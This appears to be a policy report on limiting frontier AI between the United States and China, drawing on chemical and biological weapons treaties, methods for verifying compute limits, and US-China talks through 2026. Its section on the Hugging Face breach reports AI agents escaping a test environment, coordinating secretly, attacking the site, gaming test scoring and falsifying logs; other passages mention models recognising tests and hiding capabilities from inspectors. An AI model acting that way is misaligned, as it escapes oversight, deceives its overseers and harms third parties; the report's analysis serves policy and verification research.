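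Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site at short notice, and the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state may still cover equipment or switch off computers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. This is a more promising model for AI than the Biological Weapons Convention's yearly reports, because it allows surprise visits while protecting some secrets. But no government requested a challenge inspection in the chemical treaty's first 25 years. Requesting one would risk revealing intelligence sources, finding nothing and facing a challenge in return.

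The chemical treaty's greatest success is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. The delay was mostly because old munitions are difficult to burn or neutralise safely. Inspectors watched the work, so each country could see that its old rival was disarming.

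### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy, but its forces kept using sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is too common in industry and water treatment for the treaty to list it, but using it to poison people is still illegal because the ban depends on what a chemical is used for.

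International investigators blamed Syria's government for several chemical attacks. Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council, but it had no veto in the OPCW, whose members voted 87 to 15 in April 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights. The suspension did not punish anyone for the attacks. Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

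Even so, the treaty removed most of the stockpile and made Syria's lies easier to prove. It could not make a government comply while a permanent member of the Security Council was protecting it. An AI agreement would have this problem from the start, since the United States and China both have vetoes on the Council.

Russia itself is a harder case. In 2018 two people in the English city of Salisbury fell ill from Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. The OPCW's members took about 20 months to add Novichok agents to the treaty's lists. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW called the evidence it had received by then "insufficiently substantiated", as Wasil and colleagues recount. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in an election.

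If AI rules depended on a list of dangerous abilities or training methods, taking 20 months to update it would be far too slow, because Chinese models usually match American ones in less than half that time.

### What made restraint possible

Four conditions helped governments to give up chemical weapons. The biological treaty had the first two and some of the third, but never inspection.

| Condition | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI |
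|---|---|---|---|
| Limited military value | Slow and unpredictable | Masks and suits protect well-equipped troops | Already helps armies choose targets and find software flaws |
| Moral revulsion | Strong | Strong since the First World War | Strong against some uses, weak against AI in general |
| Industry support | Drug companies accepted the ban but were wary of inspections | Chemical companies helped to design the inspections | Some chief executives want a slower pace, but limits would affect their main products |
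| International inspection | None | Routine visits, and challenge inspections on request | None |

AI differs from chemical and biological weapons most in its military value, though governments also expect it to bring economic growth, which they did not expect from those weapons. The United States and Russia destroyed chemical weapons that their armies could do without. The Soviet Union and Syria, which broke their promises most seriously, thought they needed the weapons they were hiding. Soviet planners wanted biological weapons for a war with the West, and Assad wanted chemical weapons for a civil war he was losing. This suggests that governments will be strongly tempted to cheat on any agreement that limits AI they consider essential.

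Nixon's fear of "uncontrollable consequences" has a counterpart in AI. A superintelligence that its makers cannot control would make a very poor weapon, and a government that understood this would lose nothing by giving it up. However, nobody needed convincing that an epidemic could spread back to the country that started it, whereas an AI developer can sincerely believe that its own system is safe. The system would also be profitable until it escaped control, so its owners would have a strong reason to keep going.

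Revulsion is also harder to build against something that people use at work. According to an essay published by the Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organisation, armies' use of AI is no more worrying in itself than their use of computers or electricity. The essay's greater concern is particular uses, such as autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear operations. People may well come to abhor machines that hunt soldiers as they abhor poison gas, but that would not lead them to reject the model that helps them write letters.

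The chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly out of self-interest. Companies made their money from fertiliser, plastics and medicines, and did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. The treaty also restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it, so American firms would have lost exports if the Senate had refused to ratify it in 1997. An AI agreement could create a similar motive by giving companies from member states better access to chips or customers. But chemical companies gave up almost nothing they wanted to sell, while limits on frontier models would stop AI companies from building the products their investors are paying for.

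Whether inspectors could check AI data centres is a separate technical question. Even if they could, AI would still lack the other three conditions.

### Restraint by scientists: Asilomar, 1975

Scientists have sometimes delayed research without a treaty. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked other researchers to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Berg's group worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. Researchers in many countries complied, as far as anyone knows.

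About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. More dangerous experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and the most dangerous had to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these recommendations into rules for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years, as experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than Berg's group had feared.

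The scientists at Asilomar acted before any known accident. Their pause was short and applied only to certain experiments. AI developers have copied some of this approach. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, for instance, was loosely modelled on biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions in laboratories that handle more dangerous germs.

Conditions in 1974 were unusually favourable for a pause, however. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money, and there were no products yet. The first big genetic engineering company, Genentech, opened in 1976. In March 2023, AI researchers were among thousands of people who signed an open letter asking labs to pause training on their most powerful models for at least six months, but none of the leading companies did. They would have risked losing customers and staff, while a biologist in 1974 mainly risked publishing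 later than a rival.

The organisers of Asilomar also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous. Agreement among researchers is therefore little protection against such a programme.

Not everyone accepted that scientists should judge the risks of their own work. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments in the city for several months while a panel of residents studied them. Critics raise a similar objection when AI companies propose to set safety standards among themselves.

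AI safety researchers today would have a harder job than the biologists at Asilomar, who could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Weakening an AI model makes it a less useful product, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested.

### Applying the cases to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), Greg Allen and Taniel Chan compared how the United States had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. According to Hatz's summary, they wanted policy to preserve American leadership, support peaceful uses and reduce the risk of catastrophe. These goals can conflict. When the United States closed its advanced biological weapons programme in 1969, it reduced a risk and gave up little, because it did not depend on leading in germ warfare. Many American officials regard leadership in AI as the main protection against catastrophe,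 so they are less willing to give up leadership to reduce risk.

Wasil and colleagues compared five agreements and concluded that verification is essential. The chemical weapons treaty supports this, since it has inspectors and a much better record of disarmament than the biological one. But the chemical treaty also came after the Cold War, when Russia was poorer and readier to cooperate, and its inspectors were looking for stockpiles weighing thousands of tonnes. Inspectors might have done much worse against Biopreparat in the 1970s. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of inspection from the other differences between the agreements.

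They also recommend balancing global representation with the interests of the leading AI powers. The OPCW does this by reserving some Executive Council seats in each region for countries with the most advanced chemical industries. Most of the council's decisions need only a two-thirds majority, so one country cannot block them. Washington and Beijing would probably resist such a rule for AI, because other countries could outvote either of them on something it considers vital to its security.

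In a 2022 study that Hatz covers, Scharre and Lamberth favour narrower limits on military AI. They would restrict specific, well-defined abilities when rivals want the limit and can verify compliance. This avoids the objection that nobody can ban a technology as general as electricity, but it leaves out much of what worries people about superintelligence, which is dangerous because its abilities are general.

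A ban on AI help with biological weapons, the mildest of the four agreements with China that Amodei has suggested, seems to fit these precedents best. The United States and China already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, neither would lose much wealth or power by keeping such help from terrorists, and people find the weapons repugnant. The two governments could agree to test new models for this ability and keep any that failed off the market. Open-weight models would be the main difficulty too, because China might have to keep some of its best ones closed.

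## Could limits on AI be verified between rivals?

Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement would have to find out what chips are computing, which is harder than finding tonnes of poison gas. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines AI verification broadly, as the ability to independently confirm how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly.

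Roussel and colleagues accept that even a pause in both countries' interests might be unworkable if they had no way to check on each other.

### What an inspector would have to see

Many proposals limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An agreement would ban or supervise training above a set number of operations, called a compute threshold. Compute is only a rough measure of danger, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas an inspector can estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run.

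| What the agreement limits | What an inspector would have to see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Every large group of chips, and how much training each one does | Hidden sites and false declarations |
| Chips in one place | The chips, their serial numbers and the links between them | Small groups are easy to hide |
| Dangerous capabilities | Test results from the same model that people are using | Tests are unreliable, and a model may hide what it can do |
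| Automated AI research | What researchers and AI agents ask models to do | It looks like ordinary programming, and companies keep it secret |
| Military uses | Software inside weapons and command systems | Armies will not show it, and a small model may be enough |

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement by how well states could check them. They thought states could not yet verify rules on the computing inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. They expected rules on AI in weapons to remain hard to check even then. They allowed for rapid progress in algorithms and for training spread over many sites, but assumed that governments want verification enough to pay for it.

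Verifying a rule on dangerous capabilities requires a good test and proof that the tested model is the one in use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that testing a company's public chatbot is not enough, because the company may be running a different model in private or may recognise the inspectors' questions and give them special answers. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would face both problems, so it would not be the easiest limit to verify, even though it looks like the easiest to agree on.

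Limits on AI research would be more intrusive to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests having inspectors review training code and data, and using software to scan every request to a model and every reply for signs of banned research.

### Finding the chips

A large AI data centre needs a big electricity supply and rows of cooling equipment, which help distinguish it from a warehouse in satellite pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

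Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for the largest sites, so intelligence agencies could probably find many more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but this does not show where the chips are.

A chip register would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible now, because so few companies make advanced chips or the memory those chips need. A register that both powers trusted would also have to cover Chinese factories, so Beijing would need to let monitors into the plants that supply Huawei.

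A trusted computer could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but not which building it is in. The method works only if nobody can copy the secret key that identifies the chip.

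### Checking what the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check on projects that use thousands of chips for months: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. In practice several could fail at once, because a sensor in a declared data centre can't detect chips in a secret one.

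**On-site inspection** is the most familiar method. Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and examine the cables that connect the chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that run a finished model exchange much less. An agreement could therefore require slow connections, which would leave the chips useful for running models but poor at training them.

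Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run. The operator saves copies of the model during training, and the inspectors choose a stretch between two copies and rerun it to see whether they get the same result. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat might design code and data to pass this check, and nobody has yet developed a reliable way to detect that.

Power sensors help to show whether a data centre's operator has left any computing out of its declaration. If the centre's electricity use implies 100 units of computing and the declared work accounts for only 70, the operator has to explain the other 30. But in a centre with 160,000 chips, a 5% error could hide the work of 8,000.

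Training also follows a repeating pattern, because thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and start again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to detect this pattern in a data centre's electricity use. The method worked against many attempts to disguise training, and over a long run it caught most of the disguised cases within a day. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead measures the current flowing into a chip. Its measurements come from one Nvidia model, the H200 NVL, so inspectors would still need evidence that the method works on Huawei's chips.

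**Devices that attest to a chip's work** would produce a record that the operator can't secretly change. Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which can prove what software they are running without exposing the data. Adding new features would take years, and a rival might not trust them. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China and the United States would each have to trust the other's designs.

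Harack and colleagues think separate devices, for example in the network equipment, could be ready within months of focused work. They could use older chip technology that both sides can inspect or make together. A check would go roughly like this:

1. The device turns the operator's model, code and data into a short string of characters, which reveals nothing about them but would change if anyone altered them.
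2. The operator later sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that both governments helped to build and guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the string and run the agreed tests.
4. Each government learns whether the operator passed, but neither sees the other's model.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting such a device where a group of chips connects to the outside world, to record all traffic in and out. The design is still only an outline. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until engineers had done much more work on them.

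**Whistleblowers** could report violations without any new technology, so a programme to protect them could start soon. It would work less well if few people knew about a violation, as in a small project, or if those who knew were too loyal to report it.

### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty to show how these methods could fit together. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon, so they want to prevent its development, perhaps for decades.

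Their limits depend on the number of operations in a training run. In the table, 10²⁴ means a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

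The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine. The upper limit on compute is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that amount in 2024.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre within 120 days. Governments would update their registers of these chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. The limit of 16 H100s fits the training thresholds because that many would take about a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴.

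Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would initially run the Executive Council, which could order up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. That country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the council would decide by consensus, so either power could veto an inspection of its own secret site, which an accused state cannot do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. For such sites, the proposal relies on each power's intelligence agencies, which would receive everything the treaty body learned. A veto would also look suspicious, though it would not prove a violation.

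The draft treaty offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, and cancels contracts that forbid them to speak. It also deals with Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognise. Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

Governments would respond to a violation with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Disrupting a project in the United States or China would carry the same dangers as sabotaging any nuclear power. The treaty would also deny chips to countries that stayed out, so joining would be the only way to keep buying them.

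Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty and that it would mean giving up the American lead in AI. Their proposal is most useful for working out what a strict ban would require.

### How large a secret training run would have to be

Suppose a government secretly trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the draft treaty's upper limit. Each of its chips does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the government wants to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

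In that time one chip does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so the government needs about 160,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site uses about 225 MW. That is more than 20 times the power use at which satellites can reliably find a data centre, so the government would struggle to hide the site.

But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls threefold each year. If the chips stay the same, the secret project shrinks quickly:

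| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 54,000 | 75 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 18,000 | 25 MW |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6,000 | 8 MW |

After two years, satellites could probably still find the 25 MW site. However, a patient government could use about 4,400 chips for a year instead of 18,000 for 90 days. That would take only 6 MW, too little for satellites to detect reliably. More efficient chips would reduce the power further.

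The same trend would undermine the limit of 16 chips. When the treaty began, 16 chips would need two years to train a model using 10²⁴ operations, but after two years of such progress they could train an equally capable model in about 81 days.

### Stopping the gains in efficiency

Governments could lower the compute thresholds as algorithms improved, but they would have to find ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find groups of 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about groups of 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the threshold falls.

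The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work. But one good idea can matter more than years of small improvements. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, is estimated to have cut the operations needed for training about sevenfold. A few people with ordinary computers might find the next such idea, and inspectors would have little evidence to look for.

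This is probably the weakest part of the plan, and the limits on chips depend on it. It would also require governments to watch scientists and restrict what they publish. Scher and colleagues admit that some governments could abuse these powers, but think superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

Even with slower research, a cheat could get ahead under a strict freeze without the world's largest data centre, because everyone else would have stopped. If an agreement only slowed the leading labs, a small secret project would still be far behind them.

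### Spreading training over many sites

A government could also divide its 160,000 chips among 25 sites, each using 9 MW, just under the level that satellites can reliably detect. Training across distant sites is somewhat less efficient because they have to exchange data, but Harack and colleagues assume that developers will make those losses small.

A register could stop this by keeping new chips out of secret sites. Devices on the network could also detect declared data centres exchanging unusual amounts of data. The draft treaty counts chips as one group if they have fast connections or work together, wherever they are. It also bans research into spreading training over unmonitored sites. None of these measures would find chips that were already hidden, because no inspector would have put a device on their connections.

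### Running models instead of training them

A limit on training does not restrict how developers use their chips to run trained models. A lab could take a model that complies with the limit and run a million copies as research agents, or use more computing power per answer to get better results. Much modern training also consists of running a model on problems and rewarding good answers, which makes training harder to separate from running a model.

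Slow connections between chips would not stop research agents, because each one needs only a few chips. Inspectors would have to know what the agents were working on. Companies already scan users' requests for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, but a government trying to cheat could disguise its requests or use unmonitored chips.

Scher and colleagues considered this a smaller problem in August 2025, because AI models did not yet seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence much. That judgment may be out of date, given Amodei's warning in September 2026 about recursive self-improvement. A treaty that controls only the training of new models would not stop anyone from using an existing model for dangerous research.

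### Secrets and targets

Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating without learning other secrets. The neutral data centre is meant to make that possible, but it would also become one of the world's most attractive targets for hackers, because both countries' most valuable models would pass through it.

Armies and intelligence agencies would be even less willing to let in foreign inspectors. The draft treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and fewer visits. A government that wanted to hide something at a site would then have a reason to call it sensitive. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from other secret equipment, so that an inspection exposes less.

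A chip register has another military drawback, because rivals could use it to choose targets. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips in known places, where other countries could disable them if their owner broke the treaty. But a government that fears sabotage would rather disperse and protect its data centres, as Mazarr recommends, and dispersal makes verification harder.

### The chips that already exist

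Even a perfect register of new chips would miss those that companies have already bought. Epoch could not trace roughly 4.5 million chips to a specific company. About 1.1 million of these were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to other owners. Many of those owners are probably small companies with nothing to hide, but the example above needs only 160,000 chips, not many more than smugglers may have brought into China in 2024.

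States could require owners to declare their chips, compare the declarations with sales records and then search for any undeclared chips. If no new chips could reach hidden sites, states would have to do this thoroughly only once. AI chips also last only a few years, so a secret stock would slowly become less useful unless algorithms improved faster than the chips wore out.

The search would also produce false alarms. If a government examined 100,000 industrial buildings and wrongly suspected one in every thousand, it would have 100 false alarms to check. Inspectors would need five years to visit all 100 buildings at 20 challenge inspections a year.

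Declared chips carry a risk too, because their owner could leave the treaty or expel the inspectors. In principle, a centre with 160,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations in little more than four hours. A system that takes a day to detect training could interrupt a 90-day run, but it would be too late to enforce the limit at such a centre. Destroying the chips would give other countries much more warning, since a violator would first have to make new ones, but it would also end most of today's AI services.

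### What is still unproven

Researchers have tested parts of a verification system, but no rival governments are known to have tried one on each other's data centres. Researchers disguising a training run are also much weaker opponents than a state that can design its own chips, write its own software and threaten its engineers. Useful trials would let well-funded attackers try to defeat the sensors and network devices, and would measure how often this equipment wrongly flags honest operators.

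AI itself might attack the systems used to verify limits on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build verification systems that can resist highly capable AI. Monitoring devices are computers too, so the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 makes such an attack easier to imagine. If AI could defeat these systems, simple methods such as cutting the power to a data centre would be safer than software meant to control what the chips do.

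Nobody has shown how to verify a ban that must hold for every group of 16 chips. Checking declared data centres with thousands of chips looks much more achievable, and governments could begin developing the equipment before they agree on any limits. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign customers used its chips, it might be able to replace some export bans with supervised sales. This could give China something in return for letting inspectors in, but only if it still wanted American chips.

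## What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have not agreed to limit the AI that either country builds. They have agreed to discuss AI's risks, set up a channel for reporting incidents, and keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the US Treasury secretary, their presidents also agreed in November 2026 that humans must take part in military decisions. But some of these commitments appear in only one government's account.

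### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and promised nothing. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another official dialogue.

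Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. This affirmation is still the firmest commitment on AI the two countries have made to each other.

The United States had already made a similar promise on its own in 2022, so the statement required little new of Biden. It does not cover software that detects incoming missiles or recommends a response, so a president could make the final decision himself but base it on an AI system's false alarm. The two governments also did not agree on a way to check compliance.

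### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit. On 14 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Five days later, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between governments. In the remarks quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson talked about developing and governing AI for everyone's benefit and did not mention non-state actors.

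That was the most specific aim either government gave in May. It would have been awkward for China because of its open-weight models. By September, neither government mentioned it when describing the dialogue.

### Washington, September 2026

The talks began shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during a round of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first AI dialogue within the trade negotiations, but the Geneva meeting had taken place earlier. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

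This arrangement gives the AI talks powerful sponsors who meet often. But Bessent and He also bargain over tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt the talks on safety. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that discussing chip exports at separate meetings might create a better atmosphere.

When the summit ended, each government published a short passage on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they are nearly identical. The two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again and establish a communication channel for incidents. But the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue" and expected it "in November 2026".

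The difference in names could cause confusion about what the incident channel covers. Taken literally, the American text covers incidents involving superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. American officials use the term for AI in general, so they probably don't mean it literally, but nobody should have to argue about the channel's scope in an emergency.

CBS News reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Neither passage on AI requires a government to share any particular information or restrain its developers.

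In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be more useful than a general discussion of risks, since each country could use the other's tests on its own models. But China made no such promise in its September text. Some tests would also be hard to share, because a good test of whether a model can help attack a power grid reveals something about how to attack one.

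### The round due in November

United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next round for 27 November, but by the start of December no public report had confirmed that it took place. The Shenzhen summit on 19 November does not seem to have been this round, because Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November that the round was still due that month.

Officials may have met without announcing it, or the meeting may have been delayed. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm, but the two countries would have missed the only deadline they set for the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia, which gives officials another date to work towards.

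### Shenzhen and military decisions

In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, Global Times (2026) reports. The next day, Bessent said on American television that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

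A rule covering all military decisions would forbid a drone from striking after losing contact with its pilot, but a rule covering only major military actions probably would not, because a single drone strike is a minor action.

No written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account includes Xi's general call for human control and a call by Trump for cooperation, but no specific safety mechanism. China has not publicly confirmed what Bessent described, though Xi may well have agreed to it.

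The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. Even confirming every strike might provide little real oversight. The Pentagon's AI-assisted targeting in Iran ran at more than 1,000 targets in a day, so an officer reviewing them one at a time would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

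The table shows which government has stated each commitment.

| Date | Commitment | Stated by | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both | AI in early warning and military advice; how to check compliance |
| May 2026 | A dialogue between governments on AI | Both | Agenda and aims |
| May 2026 | Keep powerful models from non-state actors | United States | How this would apply to open-weight models |
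| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Both | Which incidents count; who runs it; what follows a warning |
| 10 November 2026 | Exchange methods for testing models | United States, as an expectation | Which tests; whether a failed test would delay a release |
| 19 November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions | United States; China mentions only human control in general | Which decisions; how much human review |

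### How an incident channel would work

Neither government has published a design for the channel. Bessent says either side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident, but public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, described to VOA what it would need:

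1. Each government requires its main AI companies to report serious incidents at home.
2. The two governments agree on a threshold, meaning how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.
3. Technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes, assess reports and handle the warnings.
4. Both sides protect the sensitive information they receive, or neither will keep sending it.

Developers have to report incidents to their own government quickly if it is to warn a rival about an attack still under way. California's AI safety law of 2025 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fifteen days may be reasonable for a regulator studying what went wrong, but it is far too long for such a warning.

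Specialists also disagree about the threshold for a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold gives earlier warnings but could produce so many that nobody takes them seriously, while a high one might delay the warning until after people had been hurt.

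### The Hugging Face breach as a test

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how hard it would be to give early warning. The agents got out of their test environment during a test of their hacking abilities and attacked the model-sharing site from 11 to 13 July. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them. VOA reports that they also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

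Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Even if the incident channel had existed, American officials could not have warned anyone about OpenAI's agents before then, because OpenAI didn't know either. The earliest sign came from Hugging Face, the victim, so a reporting rule that covered only AI developers would have missed it. The rule would also have to cover companies that AI agents might attack.

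The breach meets Triolo's threshold, because agents gained unauthorised access to a company's systems. It probably does not meet Chan's, since there are no reports of it causing serious physical or economic harm. So both governments could support an incident channel and still disagree about whether to use it for the best-known AI incident so far.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, Chinese investigators would have seen an organised attack from American servers, with false records to cover it up. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, but for several days nobody could have told which this was. If Beijing had asked whether the United States was responsible, American officials would not yet have known and could only have promised to find out.

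Even that answer could help, if technical staff on both sides already knew each other. They could check whether the attack coincided with large tests at American labs, and OpenAI might have recognised its agents sooner. The Americans could also send technical signs that would help China detect the agents, and say whether OpenAI had shut them down. They would not need to hand over the model or explain how OpenAI had trained it, but they would probably have to reveal how the agents got in so that China could protect other systems. Chinese hackers could use the same information to attack American systems.

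In a similar cross-border case, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is an American ally, so it had less reason to suspect a deliberate attack than China would have.

### What the Cold War hotline did

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their leaders could communicate. One of Nikita Khrushchev's messages to John F. Kennedy had taken nearly 12 hours to arrive and be decoded. The hotline was a teleprinter link, so the leaders exchanged written messages, which gave translators time to be accurate.

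The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and the United States sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the planes were doing, so that the Soviets would not think the United States was joining the war.

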